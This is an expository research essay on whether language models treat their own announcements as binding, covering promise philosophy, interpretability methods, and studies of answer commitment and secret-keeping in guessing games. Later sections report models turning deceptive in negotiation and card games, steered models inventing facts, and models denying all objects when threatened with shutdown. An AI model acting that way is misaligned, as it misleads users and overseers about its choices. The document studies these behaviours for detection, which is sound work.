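# Do language models internally represent their own prior statements as binding?

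## What it would mean for a statement to bind a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by producing one token at a time, adding each to the text before producing the next. Developers use these models to build chat assistants and agents, which can also act through software tools. These systems often make statements about their own future conduct, such as that they will check a file before editing it or leave a certain folder alone. People who supervise them want to know how far they can rely on such statements. That depends partly on how a statement affects the model's later computation. The statement may only remain in the transcript, where the model can process it like any other text. Or the model may also hold an internal record that the statement was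 its own commitment, and use that record when it acts.

For example, four players, one of them an AI agent, start a game with ten tokens each. Every token a player puts into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gains. Before anyone moves, the agent writes "I will contribute 3 tokens," and it later contributes 3. Its contribution matches its statement, but that doesn't show why it chose 3.

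### How a chat model meets its own past

The network's weights do not change during a conversation, so the agent can get information about its earlier announcement only from the text it is processing. The usual kind of memory tool doesn't change this, because it pastes saved text back in. Software turns the whole conversation into one string using a fixed format called the chat template. Markers in the string label each message as coming from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant. These markers are the only explicit sign that the agent itself wrote "I will contribute 3 tokens". If a programmer inserts the same sentence between assistant markers by hand, a practice called prefill, the network receives an identical string.

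Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token position has a vector of some thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads this vector and adds to it. Part of what a layer adds is computed from that position alone, and the rest comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. Each earlier position has a key vector and a value vector, and the better its key matches the current position's query vector, the more its value contributes to the current position. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. When the agent writes the number in its move, its earlier sentence can influence that number only through the cache, either directly or through tokens in between that have already drawn on the sentence.

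This limits what a commitment could be. A token's cache entries depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the other players say "never mind, do as you like" after the announcement, the announcement's entries don't change, and any cancellation has to come from new entries. The same weights and the same text also give the same entries, apart from rounding. So we shouldn't expect to find a commitment in the cache that the transcript doesn't already determine, and a prefilled sentence produces the same entries as it would if the model had written it. It remains open what the network infers from the transcript, and in particular whether it infers that the statement was its own and was a commitment. For models that reason before they answer, many templates also remove the private reasoning from earlier turns, so by the time of the move the context contains the announcement of the 3 but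 not the deliberation behind it.

### Two senses of "binding"

Interpretability researchers already use the word "binding" for the way a model connects an entity with its attributes, which involves no obligation. In a text where Box Z holds coffee and Box M holds a stone, for example, the model has to connect each box with the right contents. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives an entity and its attribute the same abstract label, a binding ID, and encodes the label in the activations of both. When asked about an entity, the model retrieves the attribute with the matching label. On this account, swapping the activations of two attributes should leave the pairings intact, because the model looks up attributes by label, not position. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) added that a subspace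 of the activations mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and that intervening on this subspace affects which attribute the model pairs with which entity.

The token game requires this kind of binding. If the agent announced 3 and another player announced 5, the model must track who announced which number. A player who plans to cheat needs to track this as much as an honest one does, so linking the 3 to the assistant is at most a precondition for treating the 3 as owed.

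### What kind of act the sentence is

Promises are binding in the everyday sense, but it isn't obvious that the agent makes one by saying "I will contribute 3 tokens". Austin's *How To Do Things with Words* (1962) started the study of speech acts, the things people do by saying something. A central idea in that study is that content and force can vary separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which may be a prediction, a command or a threat. The agent's statement is ambiguous in the same way. It could be a prediction (an assertion about the future), an expression of intention, or a promise.

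The grammar of the sentence doesn't settle which it is. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* points out that the same sentence can serve as a prediction or as an expression of intention, and "I am going to fail this exam" is the standard example. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, declined to base an account of the difference on people's intuitive grasp of it. A better way to distinguish the two is by what counts as a mistake. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, retells Anscombe's story of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists say "bacon" but the man bought pork chops. The detective can fix his mistake by changing his list, but the shopper can't. Similarly, if the agent contributes 1 after all, the mistake is in its sentence if that was a forecast, and in its move if the sentence was an intention or a promise.

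Intentions also differ from promises. Most philosophers treat intending as a mental state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, although followers of Anscombe resist this. A person can intend something without saying so, but promising is a public act. Searle's *What is a Speech Act?* (1965) tries to list the conditions for promising. The speaker must speak of a future act of their own, the hearer must prefer that the speaker do it, and it must not be obvious that the speaker would do it anyway. A sincere promiser also intends to do the act. But an utterance is a promise because it counts as taking on an obligation, and an insincere promise still does this, since the speaker takes responsibility for having the intention. Searle compares the way a promise creates an obligation to the way a touchdown creates six points, since a rule does it in both cases.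 It would therefore be as odd to look for a language model's obligation in its activations as to look for the six points in the player's brain.

Some sentences with the right words still bind nobody. According to *John Austin on performative utterances*, Austin thought that the words must be spoken "seriously" and in suitable circumstances. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) treat an email that an AI agent drafts on a user's behalf as carrying no commitment of the agent's own. They also single out promises that the agent has no means to keep, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that won't run again until the user writes. The token case avoids that problem because the agent can make the move itself.

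A promise creates an obligation to the people who receive it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described them as gaining temporary authority over the matter. They can also release the promiser from the obligation. Tang and colleagues build this into their formal definition, in which a debtor owes a creditor an action unless a release condition cancels it. Owens (2006), in *A Simple Theory of Promising*, disputes the common view that people accept promises to learn what others will do. He thinks they often want the authority for its own sake. This dispute matters for the token game because an agent whose forecasts always came true would give people the information they wanted without treating any of its statements as binding.

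### From commitment stores to commitment states

One definition of commitment makes the whole question easy. According to De Brabanter and Dendale's survey of the term, *Commitment*, the logician Charles Hamblin modelled a conversation in 1970 as a set of commitment stores, one for each speaker. Each statement goes into the speaker's store and must be consistent with what the store already holds. Hamblin insisted that the device "is not psychological". People are committed to what they say even when they don't believe it. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, agrees with Hamblin that commitment is something to infer from what a person says and does in a dialogue, rather than a state of mind, but he adds a "dark side" of unstated commitments that others can only surmise.

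By Hamblin's standard, the agent is committed to 3 as soon as the sentence appears, whatever goes on inside the agent. The transcript is the commitment store, so anyone can use it to track what the agent is committed to. That helps in judging the agent afterwards, but not in predicting its move. A contrasting view comes closer to what a supervisor wants to know. Liberman argues in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* that a promise expresses a resolution to act, and that the norms on promising come from the norms on resolving.

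Below, "commitment state" means an internal representation that marks an earlier statement as the model's own undertaking and, because of that mark, changes later behaviour. In the token game, the activations would have to link the 3 to the assistant and mark it as an undertaking rather than a forecast. Removing that mark while leaving the number in place would also have to change how much the agent contributes. This definition concerns function, so a model could meet it without having any moral duties, or fail to meet it despite owing something by every rule of promising.

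### Four explanations for three tokens

The agent might have contributed 3 even if it hadn't announced it, because the same network facing the same game tends to settle on 3. The announcement and the move would then have a common cause, and neither would affect the other. To check this before considering other explanations, we can run the game many times without the announcement and measure how often the agent still contributes 3. Only the excess over that baseline when the announcement is present needs explaining.

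Copying could produce the excess, because the numeral 3 is in the context and language models tend to repeat what their context contains. If so, a remark about three chairs in the room might also produce some of the excess.

The agent might instead treat its earlier words as evidence of a good answer. An earlier computation about the game produced 3, so 3 is probably sensible, and starting over would add little. People use their own old notes this way. This doesn't require any sense of having made a promise, and a competent stranger's note would work as well.

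The agent may instead be keeping up a consistent character. It learned from human writing, where a speaker who announces 3 and then gives 3 is far more common than one who announces 3 and then gives 7 without comment. So in the most likely continuation of the transcript, the assistant does what it said it would do.

The remaining explanation is that the agent treats the words as binding, through a commitment state.

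### Five tests

The accounts predict different results when an experimenter changes the set-up. The table gives their predictions for the part of the effect above the baseline.

| Change to the set-up | Copying | Evidence | Character | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user says the sentence | Effect stays | Stays if the user seems competent | Shrinks or vanishes | Vanishes |
| A promise replaces a prediction | No difference | Little difference | Depends on the character | The promise holds more firmly |
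| A researcher alters the internal state | Only changes to the number matter | Changes to the estimate of what pays matter | Conduct shifts across the board | Changing the mark on one statement shifts that one act |
| A new incentive favours another number | Gives way as the incentive grows, promise or no promise | Collapses | Holds as far as the character would | Holds at a cost, and more so for a promise |
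| The other players release the agent | Stays | Stays | Stays, if the character merely matches deeds to words | Ends, and contributions return to baseline |

Moving "I will contribute 3 tokens" from the assistant's message to the user's also changes its meaning, because "I" now refers to the user. Rewording it as "You will contribute 3 tokens" fixes the reference but turns the sentence into an instruction. A good companion test keeps the original sentence in the assistant's message but puts it inside a draft that the agent is writing for another player. The words and markers stay the same, but the agent is no longer committing to anything, so an effect of the same size would count against binding.

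Comparing a promise with a prediction may measure a difference in emphasis rather than commitment. Searle noticed that people say "I promise" simply for emphasis, as in "No, I didn't, I promise you I didn't." If an agent follows through more often after "I promise to contribute 3" than after "I expect to contribute 3", it may only be responding to the more confident tone, which the evidence account can explain. A fairer comparison is with an emphatic prediction, such as "I am completely certain that I'll end up contributing 3."

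The incentive should come after the announcement. Suppose an agent announces that it will contribute 3 tokens, and the pot's payment to each player then falls from 0.4 to 0.1 per token. Contributing 3 tokens now costs the agent 2.7 instead of 1.8. The computation that produced the announcement could not have taken this change into account, so the announcement has lost most of its value as evidence, and an agent that still contributes 3 is doing so for some other reason. Experiments with public promises in games use similar pressure, though the evidence account is harder to rule out when payoffs stay fixed throughout.

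Releasing the agent from its promise is probably the most informative of the behavioural tests, because an agent that was only copying the number 3, or treating its earlier statement as evidence for 3, would have no reason to respond. Release leaves both the numeral and the case for 3 in place. The experimenter should look for a return to the baseline, since a released agent is still free to give 3. "You needn't contribute 3" may also suggest that the others want less, so the control is the same words from a bystander, who has no standing to release anyone. Whether models can tell who has that standing is a separate question.

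Character and binding are the hardest pair to distinguish. A model that plays a scrupulous promise-keeper has to track which of the character's sentences were promises and whether anyone has cancelled them. If it tracks them with an internal mark that causes the move, it has a commitment state by the definition above, even if the mark belongs to a part the model is playing. The character account is a rival explanation only if the behavior comes from a general tendency to match words and deeds, with no mark on any single statement. Someone who thinks genuine commitment takes more than playing a part well will find the definition too broad, and experiments on activations won't resolve that disagreement.

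### Looking inside

Altering the internal state requires tools for reading and editing activations. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, show how to use such tools to test rival explanations. They trained models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. For each algorithm that could solve the task, they derived in advance the pattern that the tools should reveal, which they call its signature. The models used one of two mechanisms. Both combine neighbouring groups of rearrangements, but one first applies a shortcut that rules out some of the possible answers. They found no evidence that the models simulate the rearrangements step by step, as one might have guessed from the outside.

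A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to read some variable from a model's activations and then tests on new examples. If a probe can tell promised 3s from predicted 3s, the activations contain that information, but as Li and colleagues stress, this doesn't show that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting only the word "promise", so it should work on "you have my word" too, and at the later position where the agent chooses its move.

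Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another and checks whether the output changes. Let the clean context contain "I will contribute 3" and the corrupted one "I will contribute 1", and let LD be the log-probability of answering 3 minus that of answering 1. Li and colleagues measure the effect of copying clean activations into the corrupted run as

NLD = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

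Suppose the clean run has a value of 4, the corrupted run −4 and the patched run 2. NLD is then 6/8, or 0.75, so the patch has restored three quarters of the difference. The patched activations evidently help determine the move, but they may only carry the numeral, as we would expect if the agent were copying. A more informative test would patch activations from a context where the agent promised 5 into one where it predicted 3. If the agent then shifts towards 5, the patch transferred a number, but if it sticks to 3 more firmly than before, the patch transferred something like a marker of commitment.

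Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs. Researchers often compute the direction by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on another, here predictions from promises. If adding it makes the agent keep to its announced number, the direction is enough to produce that behaviour. This doesn't show that the model relies on the direction without steering, because a large enough addition can produce activations that never normally occur. The direction might also make the model more agreeable in general, so the researcher has to check behaviour unrelated to the announcement.

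Ablation instead removes a component or a direction, for example by setting a component's output to zero or to its average. If the agent then no longer keeps its promise of 3 but still plays sensibly and can still report what it announced, its promise-keeping depended on the removed part. If it can no longer play sensibly, the damage was too broad for the result to show much about promise-keeping. If nothing changes, the part may still have mattered, because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

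## Whether a decision already exists when the model announces it

When the agent in the token game writes "I will contribute 3 tokens," it may not be reporting a choice it has already made. The software usually draws each token of text at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. If "3" and "5" were equally likely just before the numeral, nothing in the network favoured 3 over 5, and the draw settled the number. Writing the sentence would then have created the plan.

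An announcement made before the model has decided could still be a promise, since Searle holds that even insincere promises bind. The model could also form a commitment state afterwards, as it processes its own words. But if the decision comes first, a supervisor can check the announcement against it. In a game, for example, if the model's activations already favour choosing 1 when it announces 3, the announcement is misleading before any player has moved.

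Researchers who look for such decisions call them "commitments", by which they mean that a model is very likely to end up giving a particular answer. This is much weaker than a promise, which is owed to someone who can release the promiser from it. Most of their tasks are also questions with a correct answer rather than choices about future conduct. Related experiments test whether a model already represents the topic of a reply before its first token, or the secret it says it has picked in a guessing game.

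### When the answer stops changing

Stopping a model halfway and letting it continue to its answer can't show when it decided if the software always takes the most probable token, because the restarted run repeats the original word for word. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid this problem by using the model's probabilities. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct four numbers and asked whether the sum was even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, its parity, and "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no".

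At every token before the verdict, they calculated how probable it was that the model would continue with each answer, adding up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. They then compared the two:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.03 to continuing with the "yes" verdict and 0.004 to continuing with "no". Then δ is about 2, and "yes" has 88% of the probability that the two answers share. Almost all of the model's probability is on other text, such as the next line of the template, but δ compares only the two answers. The researchers find the first token at which a simple program can read the verdict. They then look back for the earliest token where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and the favoured answer never changes afterwards. The lead is the distance between these two tokens.

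| Task | Mean position of the verdict (tokens) | Mean lead (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43.1 | 17.4 |
| Same task, reworded instructions and labels | 53.8 | 19.7 |
| Same task, answering "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 |
| Is a + b greater than c + d? | 36.6 | 31.1 |

The lead in the parity task is less impressive than it looks. The third line gives the total, and the fourth already contains "even" or "odd". The median lead was 10 tokens, roughly the length of the last two lines, so in a typical run the preference probably settled around the time the model wrote the total, when a reader could also have worked out the verdict.

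The comparison task is better evidence, because the preference settled about five tokens into the reply on average, when the model could hardly have finished the first sum. The model answered wrongly in 16% of runs, and in eight of those the preference had settled early on the wrong answer. So δ tracks what the model will say, whether or not it's true. With the threshold raised from 2 to 8, mean leads were still 14 to 21 tokens, though a stricter replication, in which the program could read every verdict, found shorter leads.

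This definition can be applied only after the reply is finished, because the favourite could still change before then. It also doesn't show what produces the preference. When Zhang and colleagues steered the activations, the strongest setting moved δ by an average of 0.115, compared with a typical margin of about 2.6, and none of the final answers changed.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tested longer reasoning by cutting the text off after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. Confidence in the eventual answer usually jumped at a single sentence. That sentence came 13–23% of the way through the reasoning in gemma-4-26B and 43–68% of the way through in gpt-oss-20b. The study included only problems where reasoning substantially raised the model's confidence, so in these cases the answer wasn't available at the start.

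They call the text after the jump "epiphenomenal", which may be too strong. When they changed 20% of the numbers in that text, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they changed numbers before the jump. But when they changed half of the later numbers, it kept its answer in only 72% of runs, even though the earlier reasoning was unchanged. Apparently, what a model reads next can still change the answer it would give if asked now.

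### Reading the answer from activations

A more direct approach is to look inside the model before it has written any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five small models yes-or-no questions, such as whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is a plausible sentence about sports. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the residual stream at the colon. As a probe, they used the direction found by subtracting the average activation before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers.

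The probes' score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probes scored 0.99 or more on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81–0.96 on sports, and only 0.69–0.88 on logic puzzles. Reasoning also tended to help most on the puzzles, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. So the answer seems to be present early when the model doesn't need the reasoning, and to form during the reasoning when it does.

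On the anachronisms, the probe was probably detecting the model's answer rather than the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronisms right, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models along this direction at every token after the prompt, which changed answers more often than steering along a random direction of the same size. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a workshop abstract on this work by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, gives the rate as over 50%. In the smaller models, random directions also approached 50% at high strengths, about the rate that guessing would produce, so the clearest results come from the larger models. Some steered models invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others reasoned correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion.

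The researchers acknowledge that part of the effect may come from pushing the answer token itself, because the steering was still on when the model wrote its answer. They also found that their directions correspond to general concepts like "impossible". A probe of this kind may be detecting a judgement about the question that leads to the answer, rather than a separate decision about what to say. In the token game, the answer doesn't follow from such a judgement, because contributing 3 is neither true nor false.

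Tool use is closer to that case, since calling a tool is an action. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that linear probes could predict, before a reasoning model started its visible thinking, whether it would call a tool. Steering flipped the choice both ways, while steering with a true/false direction from an unrelated task flipped none. But *Why2Speak* (2026) probed four points in the reasoning of a model that can abstain from acting, and found that the decision formed late. It also warns that a probe placed after the reasoning may only be detecting what the model has just written.

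A model can also lean toward one answer early and then give another. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, told Qwen3-8B that the car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. The correct answer is "drive", because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used a second language model that answers questions about activations in plain words. Applied just before the recommendation, this tool answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. It also answered "walk" in five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving. The model may have switched answers late in those runs, or the tool may have been wrong. When Jo asked the tool an open question about what answer was coming, it was right in only 2 of 16 runs, even when its input included the answer's own tokens. Asking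 "walk or drive?" instead raised that to 11 of 16.

A model can also make a choice without revealing it in its reply. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a small Qwen model two contradictory documents, for example on whether the first Pokémon game came out in 1996 or 1989. A direction in the middle layers showed which document the answer came from, with an AUROC of 0.994, and still did after they swapped the documents' order. The model took its answer from the second document 51.5% of the time. Steering one way along this direction raised this to 74.7% of the answers that picked a side, and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Steering along a random direction had almost no effect. In a Gemma model, steering had a much weaker effect, changing 28 of 960 answers.

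Whether the model tells the user about the conflict seems to depend on something else. Even when the prompt asked the model to mention the conflict, it did so in only 35% of replies. The direction that best predicted whether it would was in a later layer, just before the reply began. Steering with this direction and a companion direction made the model mention the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where it had previously failed to.

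The timing of the readout weakens this study as evidence for a prior decision. The readout of the chosen document was strongest when averaged over the words of the answer, and much weaker at the end of the prompt, before the answer began. During the answer the model is already writing "1989", so the activations would have to carry the date whether or not the model had decided beforehand.

### When reasoning turns deceptive

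Deciding to deceive resembles the token game more closely than answering a quiz question does, because the model chooses what to tell someone. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) introduces five settings where the model can gain by making a misleading statement but is never asked to make one. In a card game, the model puts cards face down and announces their rank. In a salary negotiation, it can claim a better outside offer than it has. The software can label each run as honest or deceptive by comparing the model's statements with the actual cards and offers.

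To find when the model becomes deceptive, the researchers fixed its reasoning up to a given sentence and had it finish from there 50 times. If 10 of the 50 continuations from sentence 11 are deceptive and 35 of the 50 from sentence 12 are, the estimated probability of deception rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The researchers call a sentence a deceptive commitment juncture if it raises the probability by more than 0.3. With 50 samples on each side, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.1, so a jump of that size is unlikely to be noise.

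Such jumps appeared in 58% of deceptive traces from one model and in 41%, 26% and 16% of those from the other three, which is less often than the paper's title might suggest. On average, they came about 57–67% of the way through the reasoning. In the remaining traces, the probability presumably rose gradually or was high from early on.

The juncture sentence often states the plan. Crowd workers' majority vote predicted deception in 26% of cases when the snippet stopped just before that sentence, and in 79% when the snippet included it. So in these cases a decision exists before the announcement, but it is in the private reasoning, where anyone with access can read it.

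To check whether the activations add anything to that text, Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers to spot junctures in four of the settings and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that counted words and word pairs scored about 0.47–0.54 AUROC, close to chance. Final-layer activations reached 0.65–0.71, and summaries of where the model's attention goes reached 0.64–0.73. Combining the two gave up to 0.76. The advantage in unfamiliar settings is modest but real. However, word counts are a weak baseline, and another language model reading the same reasoning would be a stronger one. The classifiers' input also includes the juncture sentence itself, so they detect a turn the model has just written rather than predict one in advance.

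They also tried to reverse the turn to deception by patching activations. They took two continuations of the same starting text, one that turned deceptive and one that stayed honest, and copied the activations of selected attention heads from the honest one into the deceptive one. They chose the heads using only the card game, and needed between 0.8% and 8.3% of the heads, depending on the model. Patching lowered the average token probability of the deceptive sentence by 46–75% in the card game and by 31–77% in the other settings. Patching random heads mostly lowered it by less than 15%.

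That measures one particular sentence, and a model that is less likely to write it could still lie in other words. The test on actual outcomes was smaller. Steering one model through the same heads for 50 tokens cut its rate of deception from 63% to 52%. The deception label is also doubtful in some cases. In a maze setting, the model guides another player, and any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if it was an honest mistake.

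### The next word or the final answer

Suppose the agent reasons, "Player B will probably give 5, but I should give 3." Just before each number, the activations must carry what the model needs to write it, even for the 5, which is not the agent's own decision. A probe that reads 3 just before the "3" may therefore have found the agent's decision or only its next word.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the candidate a model is about to name from its final answer by studying points where the two differ. They gave models synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers, kept only runs that ended correctly, and found the first point where the model was about to name a wrong candidate, before it had named the right one. At that point they fitted the same type of probe twice, once to predict the upcoming candidate and once to predict the final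 answer.

In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the upcoming candidate 97% of the time, against 23% by chance. For the final answer it managed 22%, against 19%. Subtracting chance from each gives a gap of

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70.

Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 0.58. The probe could read the final answer later, but only shortly before the model wrote it. Its accuracy was at chance 16 tokens before the answer, 39% at four tokens and 86% at one. The probe could detect a weak answer signal, since its accuracy rose from 22% to 32% when the researchers planted an artificial one at a tenth of full strength. It could still have missed a real signal in some other form.

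This doesn't hold everywhere; if it did, it would undermine much of the evidence from probes. Han and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B with multiple-choice exam questions, using a probe that reads the whole preceding text. The probe identified the final answer at 63 percentage points above baseline, compared with 23 points for the next option letter. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the figure for the final answer was 40 points above baseline. When the model was wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time.

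The model, task, probe and positions all changed between these experiments, so it isn't clear what reversed the result. An attempt to vary the model and task separately failed because the probes didn't train reliably on the puzzles. An exploratory run of Qwen3.5-4B on the exam questions also favoured the final answer, which makes the model a less likely explanation. My best guess is the task, because models can often answer exam questions from memory but have to work through these puzzles, though the evidence doesn't establish this. That explanation would fit the pattern Cox and colleagues found.

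The objection applies to some studies more than others. The probe at the colon is fairly safe from it, because the model's next words begin its reasoning rather than giving a "yes" or "no". Resampling is also safe, because it counts how runs actually end. The readout of the chosen document is the most vulnerable, although the steering results show that the direction has some influence on the answer.

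An exploratory experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that the next word and the final answer can be separate inside the model as well. They replaced the activation just before one candidate's name with the activation from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of runs, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. Their other causal test, which steered along the probe's direction, failed its basic check, so they draw no conclusion from it.

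Even a probe that passes the two-target test shows only that the information is present in the model. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) distinguishes between representing a possible future, computing it, and letting it guide the choice, and argues that each needs its own evidence. Sion looked for traces of the path a model didn't choose in small symbolic worlds. In the final version of the experiment, the probe was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sion notes that this doesn't rule out such a representation, because a different probe might have found it.

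In the token game, an experimenter could look for an internal signal for 3 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and check that it's still readable when the agent is about to mention another player's 5. The experimenter could then change that early signal from 3 to 5. If both the announcement and the later contribution became 5, the signal would be a good candidate for a decision that the announcement reports. But the contribution might just be following the announcement, so the experimenter would also need runs where the announcement stays at 3 while the signal changes.

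## Whether a model that says it has chosen a secret has chosen one

In the token game, the announcement contains the 3, so the agent can reread it when it moves. When a model hosts a guessing game and writes "I have picked a number", the number isn't in the visible text. If the model then plays with one fixed number, it can't be getting that number from the visible text. Games like this can therefore help to distinguish a stored choice from rereading, if we can tell whether the host ever made a choice.

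### One game of Hangman

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) played a short game of Hangman with Google's Gemini 3 as host, in an app that shows summaries of the model's private reasoning. On the first turn, Gemini chose "GALAXY" in its reasoning, printed six blanks and told the player it had a word in mind. The player then asked if there was an A. GALAXY has two, but Gemini's reasoning now gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered that there was no A. On the third turn, the player asked whether the secret word appeared anywhere in the conversation. Gemini replied that it didn't, and offered to continue with a word like "RHYTHM" or "SYSTEM", both of which have six letters and no A.

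So Gemini did choose a word and then chose another, probably because the software dropped the first turn's reasoning, as many chat templates do. In that case, the KV cache can't preserve the word, because the software has to recompute the entries for the six blanks from text that no longer includes GALAXY.

Suppose a thousand players send the same opening message to a model that replies without any private reasoning, and each gets the same reply, "I have picked a number." Identical text puts the model in the same state, so it can't have picked 4 for some players and 7 for others. It could still have picked 7 for all of them.

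### Playing well without a secret

A host can get through a whole game without settling on a secret. Before each answer, it works out which secrets fit everything it has said so far, picks one at random, answers as if that were the secret, and then forgets it. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, call this a superposition host. They simulated one in Bulls and Cows, where the player tries to guess a five-digit number with no repeated digits, and the host scores each guess by how many digits are in the right place and how many belong somewhere else. Games against this host took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as games against a host with a fixed number. In theory, the two hosts produce exactly the same distribution of games if the fixed number is picked at random, so a player can't tell from the scores which one they faced.

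A lack of contradictions is therefore weak evidence that a model has chosen a secret. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) includes a *Twenty Questions* task in which the host loses only if an answer contradicts an earlier one. Gemini 2.0 Pro succeeded in 95.5% of games, but a superposition host would have succeeded in all of them.

Contradictions tell us more, because a host with a fixed number produces them only when it scores a guess wrongly. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows against ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. A program picked each guess from the numbers that still fitted ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT claimed to have a number in every game and contradicted itself in every game, first somewhere between the fourth and seventh answers. Here is how many numbers remained possible in the fourth game:

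| Answers given | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers left | 6,864 | 810 | 167 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

After six answers, 73685 was the only number consistent with all of them. The program guessed it, and ChatGPT answered +2 when the only consistent answer was +5. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT named 34785, which contradicts five of its seven answers, including the last, since 73685 scores +2−2 against 34785.

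Some contradictions are just mistakes, though. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, had models pick a secret object and answer questions such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o reached 250 questions without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. This rose to 21% when the researchers told it the object at every step, and to 27.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings of all the objects by weight, size and so on. They conclude that the main bottleneck is remembering the object. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in almost three quarters of games when it had both the object and the rankings, so many of its contradictions probably had other causes.

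### Asking several copies of the host

It's more informative to copy the conversation and ask each copy about a different secret. If a host has fixed a number from 1 to 10 and answers honestly, it will say yes to exactly one of "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on. Averaging over many games therefore gives

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1,

even if the host picks different numbers in different games. Huang and colleagues estimated this sum for 17 models, using 200 runs per question. For eleven of them it was below 0.05, which means they denied almost every number after supposedly thinking of one.

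One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, close to the correct total of 1, but this looks like a coincidence. Its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20, whereas a model with a fixed choice would have a total of 1 for every range. In the runs that gave 1.085, it said yes to 7 about 60% of the time, which taken alone might suggest that it usually had 7 in mind.

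Baldelli and colleagues applied a similar test to Hangman. After four turns they copied the game, and in one copy they told the model to reveal its word. In the other copies they asked about five words that fitted the letters so far, including the revealed word. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the rest. Four open-weight models that could see only the public conversation passed in 2–12% of games. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, while GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several. The researchers tried copying the game earlier or later only with GPT-OSS 120B, and it made little difference.

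In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) tested three models for deception using copies of a game, which they call parallel worlds. The model picked one of three to five objects and answered some questions about it. The researchers then made a copy of the game for each object that still fitted its answers, and asked in each copy whether that object was the secret. They classed the model as deceptive if it denied them all. None of the models did this under the ordinary rules. When the researchers threatened in the prompt to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen3-235B denied every object in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did.

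The models in this study did have a recorded choice. The rules required them to keep it secret, but they also had to write the selected object in a labelled field on every turn, and they received the chat history with each new question. A model that denied every object was therefore either denying what it had written or switching objects under pressure. This makes the charge of deception more plausible than in the other games, but it also means the result can't show whether a model can hold a choice it hasn't written down.

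### Drift, or no choice to drift from

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tried to track a model's secret choice through the game. They told the model to secretly pick one of ten options, numbered 0 to 9, and had another model question it. After each answer, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy, "What is the specific target's index you selected?", so that the question never appeared in the main game. They treated the probabilities of the ten possible replies as the model's "belief state".

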